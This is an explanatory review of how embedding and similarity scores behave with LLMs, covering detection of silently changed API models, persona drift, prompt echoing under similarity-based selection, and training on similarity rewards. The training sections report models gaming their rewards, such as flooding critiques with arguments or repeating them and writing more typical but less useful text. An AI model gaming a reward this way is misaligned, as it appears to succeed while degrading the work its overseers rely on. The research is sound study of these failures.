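A served model can change without its users noticing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

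The best-known test for such changes compares strings of text and uses no embeddings. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had an original model and altered versions of it continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with about ten completions of up to 50 tokens per snippet. They compared the completions using MMD with several string kernels. The most effective was the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two completions have the same token. If each word is one token, "never give honey" and "never feed honey" match in two positions. With this kernel, the test in effect compares how often each token appears at each position.

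The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across the alterations in the main experiment. The table shows how much power varied between them. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions store the model's numbers less precisely, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own output.

| Model | 4-bit version detected | 8-bit version detected | Watermark detected | False alarms |
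|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

Complete replacements were easier to detect. The test caught every swap except some between Llama models. It also detected the change when Gao and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3 8B on code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

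Later work confirms that small changes are hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the Hamming test's power stayed below 20% for lower-precision versions of smaller models, and two copies of the same model could be quite far apart. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a method that compares one completion from the service with about 100 from a trusted local copy, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. The method detected replaced models better than MMD did, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

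*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses embeddings to detect changes in an LLM service. The monitor sends the service a fixed set of prompts, 800 requests in all, and embeds the very short replies. It compares them with earlier replies using energy distance, a close relative of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and accumulates evidence over successive rounds to limit false alarms.

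They tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves, changing one thing at a time. It caught a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or an 8-bit version in the next hourly round. A small reduction in sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, took 18 rounds to detect. Each change produced one alarm.

These results show that embeddings can detect a changed model, but not that they do so better than string kernels. Gao and colleagues tested only string kernels, Leshin and colleagues tested only embeddings, and the two groups used different models and amounts of text. The evidence for the string tests is more detailed and includes power and false alarm rates for many models.

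Small changes in word choice often reveal that a model has been modified, which is another reason to expect string comparison to do well here. An encoder that kept only meaning, as developers usually want, would discard that evidence. The sensitivity to wording that Frias found in real encoders may be part of why the embedding monitor works.

Newer methods use even less text. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only the first token of each reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At minimum temperature, a model normally starts with the same token every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change to the model can alter which one it produces. The method matches those that require access to the model's token probabilities, and it costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next-best test based on text alone. Where a provider reveals those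 probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of additional training. In that study, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

Developers can also track ordinary features of the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, told language models apart by comparing features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how a single number is distributed in two samples. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), this test is already standard in commercial monitoring tools. A shift in sentiment is easier to interpret than a shift in an embedding, because the developer knows what a sentiment score measures.

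### Agents that leave their role

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) measures whether a model keeps to a persona by asking it the same three questions repeatedly. They cover the values behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. The model answers them before a conversation starts and again at set points during it, in a separate call so that the questions don't affect the conversation. The drift score comes from comparing each later answer with the original one.

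They used this score to test a new way of presenting the conversation to each model, which labels every message as the model's own or its partner's. They compared it with an ordinary transcript for 50 personas, with three conversations each. Human annotators separately checked conversations for role confusion, where a model takes on its partner's role, as when a model playing a client starts giving advice. The table shows how much drift changed with the new labels and what share of conversations had role confusion before and after.

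| Model in both roles | Drift in values | Drift in coping | Drift in motivation | Role confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.024 | −0.042 | −0.031 | 82% to 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.036 | −0.031 | −0.006 | 41% to 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.008 | 19% to 0% |

The drift scores fell along with role confusion, which gives them some support. But the size of the fall in drift is a poor guide to how much role confusion improved. Qwen-Plus and GPT-4o-mini had similar changes in drift, although role confusion fell by 19 percentage points in one and 82 in the other. GPT-4o-mini also had the smallest reduction in values drift of the three models.

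The annotators judged role confusion, not the answers to the three questions, so the study doesn't directly validate the drift score. Luo and Laban justify the score by assuming that rewording an answer barely changes its embedding. Many of Frias's faithful rewrites scored lower than reversals, which is evidence against that assumption. A model might also describe its persona correctly when asked but ignore it in the conversation.

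Cosine similarity can miss a persona even when a model's internal states contain the information needed to identify it. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 30 personas and recorded their internal states over 15-turn conversations. They then tried to identify the persona both by finding the recorded states with the highest cosine similarity and by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each number in a state. Both methods are scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

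| Model | Cosine similarity | Linear probe | Cosine on 10 learned directions | Cosine on the 10 directions with most variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.972 | 0.909 | 0.749 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.556 | 0.733 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.574 | 0.804 | 0.709 | 0.537 |

Cosine did much better when Sun and colleagues kept only ten directions that the probe had identified as useful, but slightly worse when they kept the ten with the most variation. Developers who compress embeddings before comparing them, as tianpan.co recommends, may therefore discard the information they want to track. This evidence is indirect because the study used models' internal states, not embeddings of their output. The gap between cosine and the probe did not grow steadily over the conversation, so long conversations don't seem to cause it.

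Embedding distance works well for detecting one obvious failure, in which models start repeating themselves. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, had two models reply to each other for 25 turns, starting from 50 different sentences. In 35 of the 50 runs, the models ended up repeating the same or similar text. Of four measures, the cosine distance between consecutive outputs gave the clearest signal, dropping sharply and staying low. The models were older ones without training to follow instructions, so this rate is a poor guide to how often current agents repeat themselves. A monitor that treats low distance as a sign of stability would have scored these loops as stable.

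Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines embedding similarity with other signals in an Agent Stability Index, on which 1 means perfect stability:

ASI = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioral boundaries

Each term averages three measurements. The cosine similarity of outputs is one of the three under response consistency, so its weight in the index is only 0.10. If output similarity fell from 1 to 0 while every other measurement stayed perfect, the index would fall to 0.90, well above the alarm threshold of 0.75.

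Rath reports that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, but all 847 workflows and the labels that marked outputs as correct were simulated, so this isn't evidence about real agents. The comparison is also partly circular. Rath presents a threefold rise in human interventions as a consequence of drift, but the rate of human intervention is one of the index's 12 components.

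Developers can compare the actions of tool-using agents instead of their text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools an agent picks in a set of standard situations. It treats two choices as alike only if the agent picked the same tool in the same situation, so with enough samples the test can detect any change in how often the agent picks each tool. It would detect an agent that started deleting files instead of archiving them, even if the agent's messages stayed similar.

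### Why an alarm is not a verdict

Embedding distance is best at detecting changes that affect many responses or most of their words, such as new topics in users' prompts, a replaced model or a loop of repeated text. It is poor at detecting a rare reversal or a small edit to an agent's instructions. The deployed guard that Frias tested missed all 56 such edits.

Embedding distance can correctly detect a change without showing whether the change was an improvement. Cosine similarity and MMD are both symmetric, so swapping the old and new outputs gives the same score. For example, a chatbot that stops recommending honey for babies gets the same drift score as one that starts recommending it.

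In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. For Llama-3.1 8B, the table compares how often the test flagged each service with the service's accuracy on the same 20 programming tasks. Meta's own version scored 67% at full precision and 39% at half precision, and the researchers accepted either as a reference.

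| Provider | Share of tests that flagged it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 29% | 72% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 68% |
| Amazon | 100% | 52% |
| Groq | 98% | 26% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 6% |

The test flagged Fireworks as consistently as Perplexity, although one was as accurate as Meta's full-precision version and the other failed almost every task. The distance was more informative than the flag alone. Across pairs of versions, it explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, but it did not show which version was better.

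Some alarms are triggered by changes that may not matter to users. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a service run by the company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Other changes improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. Dima and colleagues report that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found this when they compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from several months apart.

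Gao and colleagues suggest that people should check the quality of the outputs when the distance is large. For tasks that software can check, such as programming, a developer can track accuracy directly instead of distance.

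## What happens when responses are chosen for similarity to the prompt

A developer can use prompt-response similarity to decide what a user sees without using it to train the model that writes the replies. A chatbot might pick the highest-scoring reply from a stored list, favor words related to the prompt as it writes, or write several replies and send the one that scores highest. These methods favor replies that repeat the prompt, because an exact copy always scores 1, the maximum, when the same encoder processes both texts.

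The main experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used models far smaller than today's. Researchers have since studied how to train encoders to resist misleading matches and why language models copy their prompts.

### A chatbot that repeated its users

Engineers at the chatbot company Replika built a system that picks its replies from a fixed list, and found that it could echo the message it was answering. Given "What is the purpose of living?", it might reply "What is the purpose of existence?" In *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*, Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2018) attribute this to the training data. People in a conversation often mention the same things, so a network that learns to match messages with replies ends up matching texts that mean the same thing.

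Their system used two encoders with separate weights, one for messages and one for replies, and scored each pair by cosine similarity. With separate encoders, a copied message has no guarantee of the top score, so the experiment could have gone either way. The training data were 79 million pairs of a tweet and a reply to it. At each step, training took a message, its true reply and a wrong reply, and computed

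loss = max(0, 0.05 − score of true reply + score of wrong reply)

If the true reply scores 0.60 and the wrong one 0.58, the loss is 0.03, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the wrong reply scores 0.55 or less, the loss is 0 and the pair has no further effect.

Fedorenko and colleagues trained three versions of the system that differed only in where the wrong replies came from. The first drew them at random. The second used hard negatives, which are wrong replies that the system scored highly. It chose the highest-scoring wrong reply in the current batch that scored at most 0.05 below the true reply. The third also allowed users' messages as wrong replies, so that the system could learn not to repeat them. These messages made up as much as half of the wrong replies in a batch.

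Each version ranked about 1,000 candidates for each of 509 messages from human conversations. The candidates included every reply and every message, so an exact copy of the message was always available. The table also includes the first version with a simple filter that deleted exact copies from its results. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the true reply is nearer the top.

| Wrong replies used in training | Average position of the copy, counting from zero | Average precision | True reply in top ten |
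|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 0.9 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Random replies, exact copies deleted afterwards | n/a | 0.16 | 48% |
| Hard negatives from replies | 0.49 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Hard negatives from replies and messages | 19.43 | 0.17 | 53% |

The first version usually ranked a copy of the prompt first or second. The second, trained on harder wrong replies, echoed the prompt even more, but also ranked the true reply in the top ten more often. Only the third version, which treated copied messages as mistakes, moved the copy well down the list. Asked "What is the purpose of dying?", the first version ranked the same question at the top, while the third chose "To have a life."

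The third version reduced echoing without eliminating it. At position 19, the copy was still in the top 2% of candidates, and it outscored the true reply by 0.09 on average. It fell down the list because other replies overtook it. One possible reason echoing persisted is that the rule for choosing hard negatives skipped any wrong reply that scored above the true one, because such extreme cases disrupted training. The system therefore could not use a copy as a negative example while the copy outscored the true reply, which is when correction was most needed.

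Deleting exact copies produced most of the improvement in average precision, but that filter can't remove a paraphrase like the one about the purpose of existence. It also removes some good replies. For "Hello", the third version's top three replies were "Hey, sweetie", "How's life?" and "Hello", and the last is a normal answer.

According to Fedorenko and colleagues, earlier tests missed the problem because they included only a few wrong candidates, which rarely resembled the prompt. A developer can detect the problem by adding the prompt and a paraphrase of it to the candidates and checking where they rank.

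### Steering each word toward the prompt

Chatbots that wrote their own replies often gave safe, dull ones such as "I don't know". Baheti, Ritter and colleagues tried to fix this in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) by favoring words that matched the prompt in topic and in embedding. They tested the method on 1,000 lines from films. Crowdworkers found 53% of the steered replies rich in content, compared with 43% of replies from the same kind of system without steering. They rated 45% of the steered replies and 46% of the unsteered ones plausible, which is not a significant difference.

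The system needed many candidates to keep its replies plausible. It kept 200 and re-ranked them with a separate model, which estimated how likely the prompt was given the reply. With only ten candidates, the replies were just as rich in content, but the share of plausible ones fell to 38% with re-ranking and 35% without it. Even the full system could give odd replies, such as answering "here's your jacket!" with "you can stick your shirt in it!" Baheti and colleagues always used the topic and embedding bonuses together, so their study doesn't show what embedding similarity contributed on its own.

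See and colleagues tested embedding similarity separately. Their chatbot often ignored what its partner had just said. If someone mentioned that their grandfather had died, for example, it might ask whether they had any pets. To keep it on the subject, they added a bonus to the score of each possible next word:

new score = score so far + log(probability of the word) + weight × cosine(word, partner's last message)

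A word with a cosine of 0.6 to the message gets a bonus of 3 at a weight of 5, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 20. At a weight of 11, the bonus is 6.6 and the multiplier is about 735. A word like "the", which has little to do with any subject, gets almost no bonus. With a large enough weight, another related word scores higher than the ordinary words that a sentence needs.

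The table shows what happened when the partner asked whether the chatbot often went out for coffee.

| Weight | Reply | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. | −0.02 |
| 5 | I do, usually at starbucks. | 0.40 |
| 8 | Not usually, especially when you drink latte. | 0.59 |
| 11 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. | 0.72 |

A moderate weight improved this reply. Higher weights kept raising the cosine after the reply had stopped making sense.

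See and colleagues then had people talk to 28 configurations of the chatbot that varied in repetition, use of rare words, question-asking and relatedness to the partner's message. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each configuration after a six-turn conversation. The next table covers the five relatedness weights. The ratings run from 1 to 4, with a margin of about 0.1, and the cosines come from a separate set of conversations.

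| Weight | Average cosine with the partner's message | Enjoyable to talk to | Listens | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 2.63 |

No relatedness weight scored better than a weight of zero on any of these ratings. Pushing the replies away from the partner's message lowered the ratings, so relatedness matters up to a point, but the weight that produced the highest cosine similarity had the worst ratings. In the same dataset, human replies had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the message before them. A check that scored replies by similarity would have ranked the least enjoyable version of the chatbot above human replies.

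The result at a weight of 5 surprised See and colleagues. Before the study, they had looked at 100 examples and found that the model ignored the user less often at this setting. Crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener, though the difference is within the margin of error. See and colleagues suggest that the steered model made less sense because it took more risks with rare words, and that crowdworkers were bothered more than the researchers by slight nonsense and less by bland, unrelated replies.

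The researchers also tried to teach the chatbot relatedness during training by labeling each example with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the message and the reply. The model barely learned the connection, so they tested only word-by-word steering with human participants.

Steering also made the chatbot parrot its partner, so See and colleagues had to block it from reusing any two-word sequence that the partner had written. All five configurations in the table include this block. The chatbot therefore produced the lists of related words when it could no longer use the easier method of copying its partner's phrases to get a high score.

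This was a small model from 2019 that used older word embeddings, and its task was small talk between strangers. The method also changes each word as the model writes it, which can break a sentence in a way that choosing among finished replies can't. A current chatbot steered by similarity might stay fluent, so the nonsense lists are a poor guide to how it would fail. The ratings are better evidence for the more general point that, among replies that already make sense, more similarity to the prompt didn't improve the conversation.

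### Copying that nobody rewarded

Some language models copy their prompts even when no score rewards it. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied this in six instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and in compressed versions of three of them. They counted a response as a full echo if it began with the entire prompt, and as a partial echo if it began with at least 40% of the prompt and then diverged. These definitions exclude paraphrases of the prompt and quotations from it later in the response.

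The experiment used two sets of 384 prompts. The first set contains short texts written by models, each of which a model had partly copied in at least one of ten attempts. For the second set, each model received its own last answer as a new prompt, ten times in a row, and only the tenth answer was kept. The table gives the share of full and partial echoes on the second set. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word.

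| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.01% | 0.52% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.29% | 1.56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.13% | 3.65% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 8.95% | 9.11% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.27% | 12.50% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, compressed | 5.51% | 15.36% |

Echoing was usually more common at low temperatures, so it is the model's most likely response to some prompts, not just an unlucky random choice.

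Okulska and colleagues considered two causes. The first was memorization, in which the model continues a text it saw in training. For OLMo, the first five words of 33% of the echoed prompts appeared in its public training data, compared with 9% of prompts that didn't cause echoes. For SmolLM2, the figures were 26% and 18%. A five-word match in a large dataset is weak evidence of memorization, and most of the echoed prompts had no such match.

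The second cause was induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Okulska and colleagues took 128 prompts that had not caused echoes and forced each response to start with the prompt's first five tokens. The models kept copying in 8% to 40% of cases. When the researchers disabled the 16 heads that copied most strongly, Gemma's echo rate over both prompt sets fell from 4.97% to 0.00%. Disabling 16 random heads lowered it only to 4.65%. These results are good evidence that induction heads sustain an echo once it has begun, but they explain less about why the model starts one.

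These rates don't show how often users see echoes, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause them. Many of the prompts were statements in the style of a chatbot's answer, with no request for the model to act on. Nothing in the study rewarded similarity, so it measures spontaneous copying rather than gaming. This matters because a selection step can only pick from what a model produces, and some models produce copies.

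### Choosing the best of several replies

Best-of-n selection means sampling n replies to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Scoring replies by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the prompt's would be the most direct modern version of the Replika experiment, but there appears to be no published test of this from 2025 or 2026.

Two recent best-of-n methods use embeddings without comparing the response with the prompt. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) embeds all the candidate answers, computes their center and looks for the answer that best represents the group. A response that echoes the prompt would gain nothing from doing so unless many other candidates echoed it too. *SCATR* (2026) trains a scorer on the writing model's internal representation of each response, so it needs examples of known quality.

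In the closest test, which Wang and colleagues ran alongside FLIP, choosing the response that shared the most words with the prompt did worse than taking a single sample. An encoder might do better because it can match related words, or it might also give higher scores to responses that restate the question.

The effect of choosing by similarity probably depends on the number of samples. In Marín's test of answers written from memory, the correct answer was usually closer to the question, so similarity could help choose between two ordinary replies to questions like those. But if 1% of a model's replies were exact copies of the prompt, a set of 16 independent samples would contain at least one copy 15% of the time, and a set of 100 would contain one 63% of the time. With a single encoder, a copy would always be chosen over the other replies, so selection can make a rare failure common without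 changing the model.

A filter could remove exact copies of the prompt, and the chosen reply would then be the remaining one closest to the prompt. A modern experiment would need to measure whether that reply is usually a good answer or a polite restatement of the prompt, by having people rate the chosen replies for several values of n, the number of candidate replies.

### Which remedies help

Training on copied prompts as negative examples is the remedy against copying with the best direct evidence, but it can't lower a copy's score if the same encoder processes the prompt and the response without role labels. Fedorenko and colleagues could lower the score because they used separate encoders for the prompt and the response.

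The first Replika version also had separate encoders, but without those examples it still ranked the copy near the top. Separate encoders can also make search worse. *SamToNe* (Moiseev, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues, 2023) compared designs on five question-answering datasets. With standard training, a single shared encoder ranked the right answer first 44.7% of the time on average, compared with 42.3% for two fully separate encoders. Two encoders that shared only their last layer did best, at 45.9%.

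Moiseev and colleagues also added other users' questions to the wrong answers in training. Their method increases this fraction, where each text's weight grows exponentially with its similarity to the question:

weight of the right answer / (weights of all answers in the batch + weights of all other questions in the batch)

This raised the three averages to 46.4%, 44.0% and 47.9%. The method resembles the Replika remedy, except that it never treats a question's own copy as a wrong answer. It couldn't easily do so, because all the questions go through the same encoder and the copy would always score 1. At the temperature used, 0.01, a copy would get e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight of a right answer scoring 0.8, and would outweigh every other example. The tests didn't include copied questions among the candidates, so the gains in search don't show whether echoing fell.

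Newer encoders differ on whether to use other questions as wrong answers in training. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) left them out because they lowered performance on most tasks, possibly because some of them meant the same thing as the original question. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) includes them to keep questions and answers from settling in separate regions of the embedding space, but it excludes duplicates, including copies of the question itself. Its encoder labels each text as a query or a target, so a copy of the question labeled as a target can score below 1. A developer could add such copies as wrong answers in further training, much as Fedorenko and colleagues did, and then test whether they still rank near the top.

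Other researchers have used replies that are on topic but wrong, rather than copies. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) creates replies that closely match a conversation's content but contain an error that makes them inappropriate. Training a ranking model on these replies should make it learn more than shared content. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) had a large language model write the misleading replies because paying people to write them is expensive. Their examples improved reply selection more than those from other automatic methods.

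For the honey question, such a negative example could be the reply that recommends honey. This addresses the more dangerous mistake, but someone has to know that the reply is wrong, and the training has to generalize to medical questions the encoder hasn't seen. Frias's repairs and Cao's negation weights both lost most of their benefit on new kinds of text, so a developer would need to test this on questions unlike those in training.

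Overlap penalties can lower a reply's score for each phrase it shares with the prompt, and they need no new training. See and colleagues' version helped even without steering replies toward the partner's message. The chatbot with extra repetition blocks scored 2.97 for enjoyment, compared with 2.82 for their main repetition-controlled version, although some of the gain may come from blocking repeats within a reply.

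However, the block did not protect the similarity score, because the chatbot found another way to reach a high cosine. An overlap penalty also misses responses that echo the prompt in synonyms, such as one asking whether an infant may have honey when they are coughing. It can penalize good answers too, because a clear warning about honey has to mention honey and will often repeat the baby's age.

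## What happens when models are trained on similarity to a reference

Unlike choosing replies by similarity, training on a similarity score changes the model itself, so anything that raises the score becomes more common in its writing. In five experiments from 2026, researchers compared the model's output with a trusted text instead of the prompt. The model couldn't see the trusted text, so it couldn't use the easiest trick, which is copying, but other ways to game the score remained possible.

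### From score to training signal

GRPO, the method behind the FLIP training runs, raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its advantage over the others sampled for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four responses have cosines of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 with the reference, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Cosines of 0.900, 0.902, 0.904 and 0.906 give the same advantages, so closely bunched scores are a problem for a fixed threshold but not for this formula. However, the formula also magnifies noise, so a gap of 0.002 that comes only from word choice can affect training as much as a gap of 0.02 that comes from a real mistake.

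Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the score only to pick pairs. A developer samples several responses, labels a high-scoring one "preferred" and a low-scoring one "rejected", and trains the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a response, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β is a constant such as 0.1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It can fall even if both become less likely, so training on high-scoring responses doesn't guarantee higher scores.

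Training on a similarity score can go wrong in two ways. A model can game the score, raising similarity while the text gets worse. Or the score can carry too little information for either similarity or quality to improve. Extra checks may stop gaming, but they can't add information that the score lacks.

### More similar and less useful

An organization may want realistic training text without exposing its private documents. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write documents resembling a private collection it never read. The model's reward was the average similarity between a synthetic document's embedding and those of all the private documents, usually with random noise added for privacy.

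Xu and colleagues expected gaming, so they also checked whether each document followed its prompt. GPT-4o rated how well it did, and a program compared its length with the length requested. A document that failed either test got a reward of 0, however similar it was to the private documents.

They then removed the check in an experiment on medical abstracts that used no privacy noise. To measure how useful the synthetic abstracts were, they trained two small language models on them and counted how often each model correctly predicted the next token in real abstracts.

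| Source of the synthetic abstracts | Average cosine with real abstracts | GPT-2 accuracy | BERT-small accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.44 | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained on similarity with the prompt check | 0.47 | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Trained on similarity alone | 0.56 | 36.9% | 16.3% |

Training on similarity alone produced the abstracts most similar to the references, but they were less useful than those from training with the check. For BERT-small, they were even less useful than the untrained model's abstracts. GPT-2 still gained from them, so the reward had taught the generating model something. The result comes from one dataset, and the losses of 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points are modest.

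The synthetic abstracts had a higher average similarity to the real ones (0.56) than the real ones had to each other (0.54), which was a warning sign. The reward formula allows this. When embeddings have length 1, a text's average cosine similarity to the collection is the dot product of its embedding and the collection's average embedding, m. The highest possible value is the length of m, which is the score of a perfectly typical text, one whose embedding points in the same direction as m. The real documents' average similarity to each other is the square of that length. If the square is 0.54, the length is about 0.73, so a perfectly typical abstract could score about 0.73, and a model could get that score every time by repeating that abstract.

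The model doesn't seem to have written one abstract repeatedly. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of embeddings, was 0.45 without the check and 0.46 with it. Repeating one abstract would have removed most of the spread in its outputs' embeddings.

The choice of encoder also mattered. With the check in place, BERT-small's accuracy was 16.9% when the reward came from the smallest of three encoders and 18.5% when it came from the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. The lower figure was no better than BERT-small's accuracy with text from the untrained model.

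### Floods of criticism

Models also game similarity scores that don't use embeddings. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LLM judges to compare two responses, write a critique and name the better one. A judge rewarded only for its verdict can guess, since there are just two options. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with a correct verdict at a rate of 26%.

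The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques that resembled one written by a person. A language model extracted the arguments from both critiques and matched them, so the score measures shared arguments, not cosine similarity.

At first they used recall, the share of the person's arguments that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to write an excessive number of criticisms. Its training reward rose, and its results on benchmarks got worse. Extra criticisms can only help recall, as this invented example shows for a person who made two arguments:

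| Model's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arguments, 1 of which matches | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 arguments, 2 of which match | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Wang and colleagues switched to F1 because it penalizes the flood. In longer training runs, the model instead repeated the same critique many times, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for either kind of gaming or for the effect of this fix.

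Recall had looked like the best choice before training. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled as sound or flawed, recall over all the arguments agreed with the labels 94% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, compared with 86% for F1. But the models that wrote those critiques had not been rewarded for flooding the scorer with arguments. A score's agreement with people on ordinary outputs, which most validation studies of BERTScore measure, is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a reward.

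### When BERTScore teaches almost nothing

Interpretability researchers have tried BERTScore as a signal for training models to describe another model's internal state. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reads a short text, and a second model, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the text from the first model's internal state. This setting suits a reference-based score because the original text is a perfect reference.

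Zhao and colleagues first trained the inverter with ordinary supervised learning. They then sampled eight reconstructions of each text, used a score to choose a preferred and a rejected one, and trained with DPO. They compared BERTScore with two scores based on content. For each content score, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a question using only the reconstruction, then graded the answer against the original text. "Gist" questions were about the main point, and "detail" questions were about something specific. The table gives results on 1,560 new texts.

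| Score used to choose the pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore itself, so this was not a case of gaming. Its only visible benefit was eliminating badly repetitive reconstructions, which had made up just 0.8% of the total. Training on the content scores produced reconstructions that recovered much more information, but BERTScore fell. A developer who tracked progress with BERTScore would have wrongly concluded that this training had failed.

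Training on BERTScore may have added little because supervised training had already pushed the inverter to reproduce the original word by word, which is close to what BERTScore rewards. The remaining differences among eight attempts may have come mostly from chance wording. The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because Zhao and colleagues used the same number of pairs for BERTScore as for gist and kept those with the largest gaps in score.

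The comparison favors the content scores, since Qwen3-32B both chose the training pairs and graded the results. On a separate set of answers, its grades correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4.1-mini's, so the gains are unlikely to come only from biases in Qwen3-32B's grading.

Some of the fall in BERTScore also reflects a real loss. After training on gist, the F1 score for matching the original's names and numbers in the reconstruction fell from 0.232 to 0.201. Zhao and colleagues' main system therefore adds this F1 score to the reward, with a weight of 0.3. This kept the F1 score at 0.228 but gave a somewhat lower gist score (0.334).

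Training on content scores can also encourage repetitive output. Over four rounds of training with the combined reward, the gist score of one version of the main system's inverter rose from 0.346 to 0.625, but the share of badly repetitive reconstructions rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

### Tibetan translation and headlines

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an embedding reward to improve a model that knew little Tibetan. They first trained it on 5,000 supervised examples of translation between Tibetan and Chinese, so that it could at least produce usable text. They then trained it with GRPO on about 90,000 more, rewarding high cosine similarity between the embeddings of its translation and a reference. For comparison, they gave another copy of the model ordinary supervised training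 on all the data.

| Training | BLEU | Cosine with reference | Chinese reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 examples | 0.395 | 0.559 | not given |
| First 5,000, then embedding reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 47.0 |
| Supervised training on everything | 0.601 | 0.828 | 41.8 |

The rise in cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because the model was trained directly to increase it. The rise in BLEU is better evidence, since BLEU counts shared word sequences and was not part of the reward.

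Supervised training still produced better translations. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, preferred them 59.2% of the time and the reward-trained model's 33.5% of the time. For headlines, where many different answers can be good, the judge preferred the reward-trained model's 51.2% of the time and the supervised model's 35.1%, although the supervised headlines shared more words with the references.

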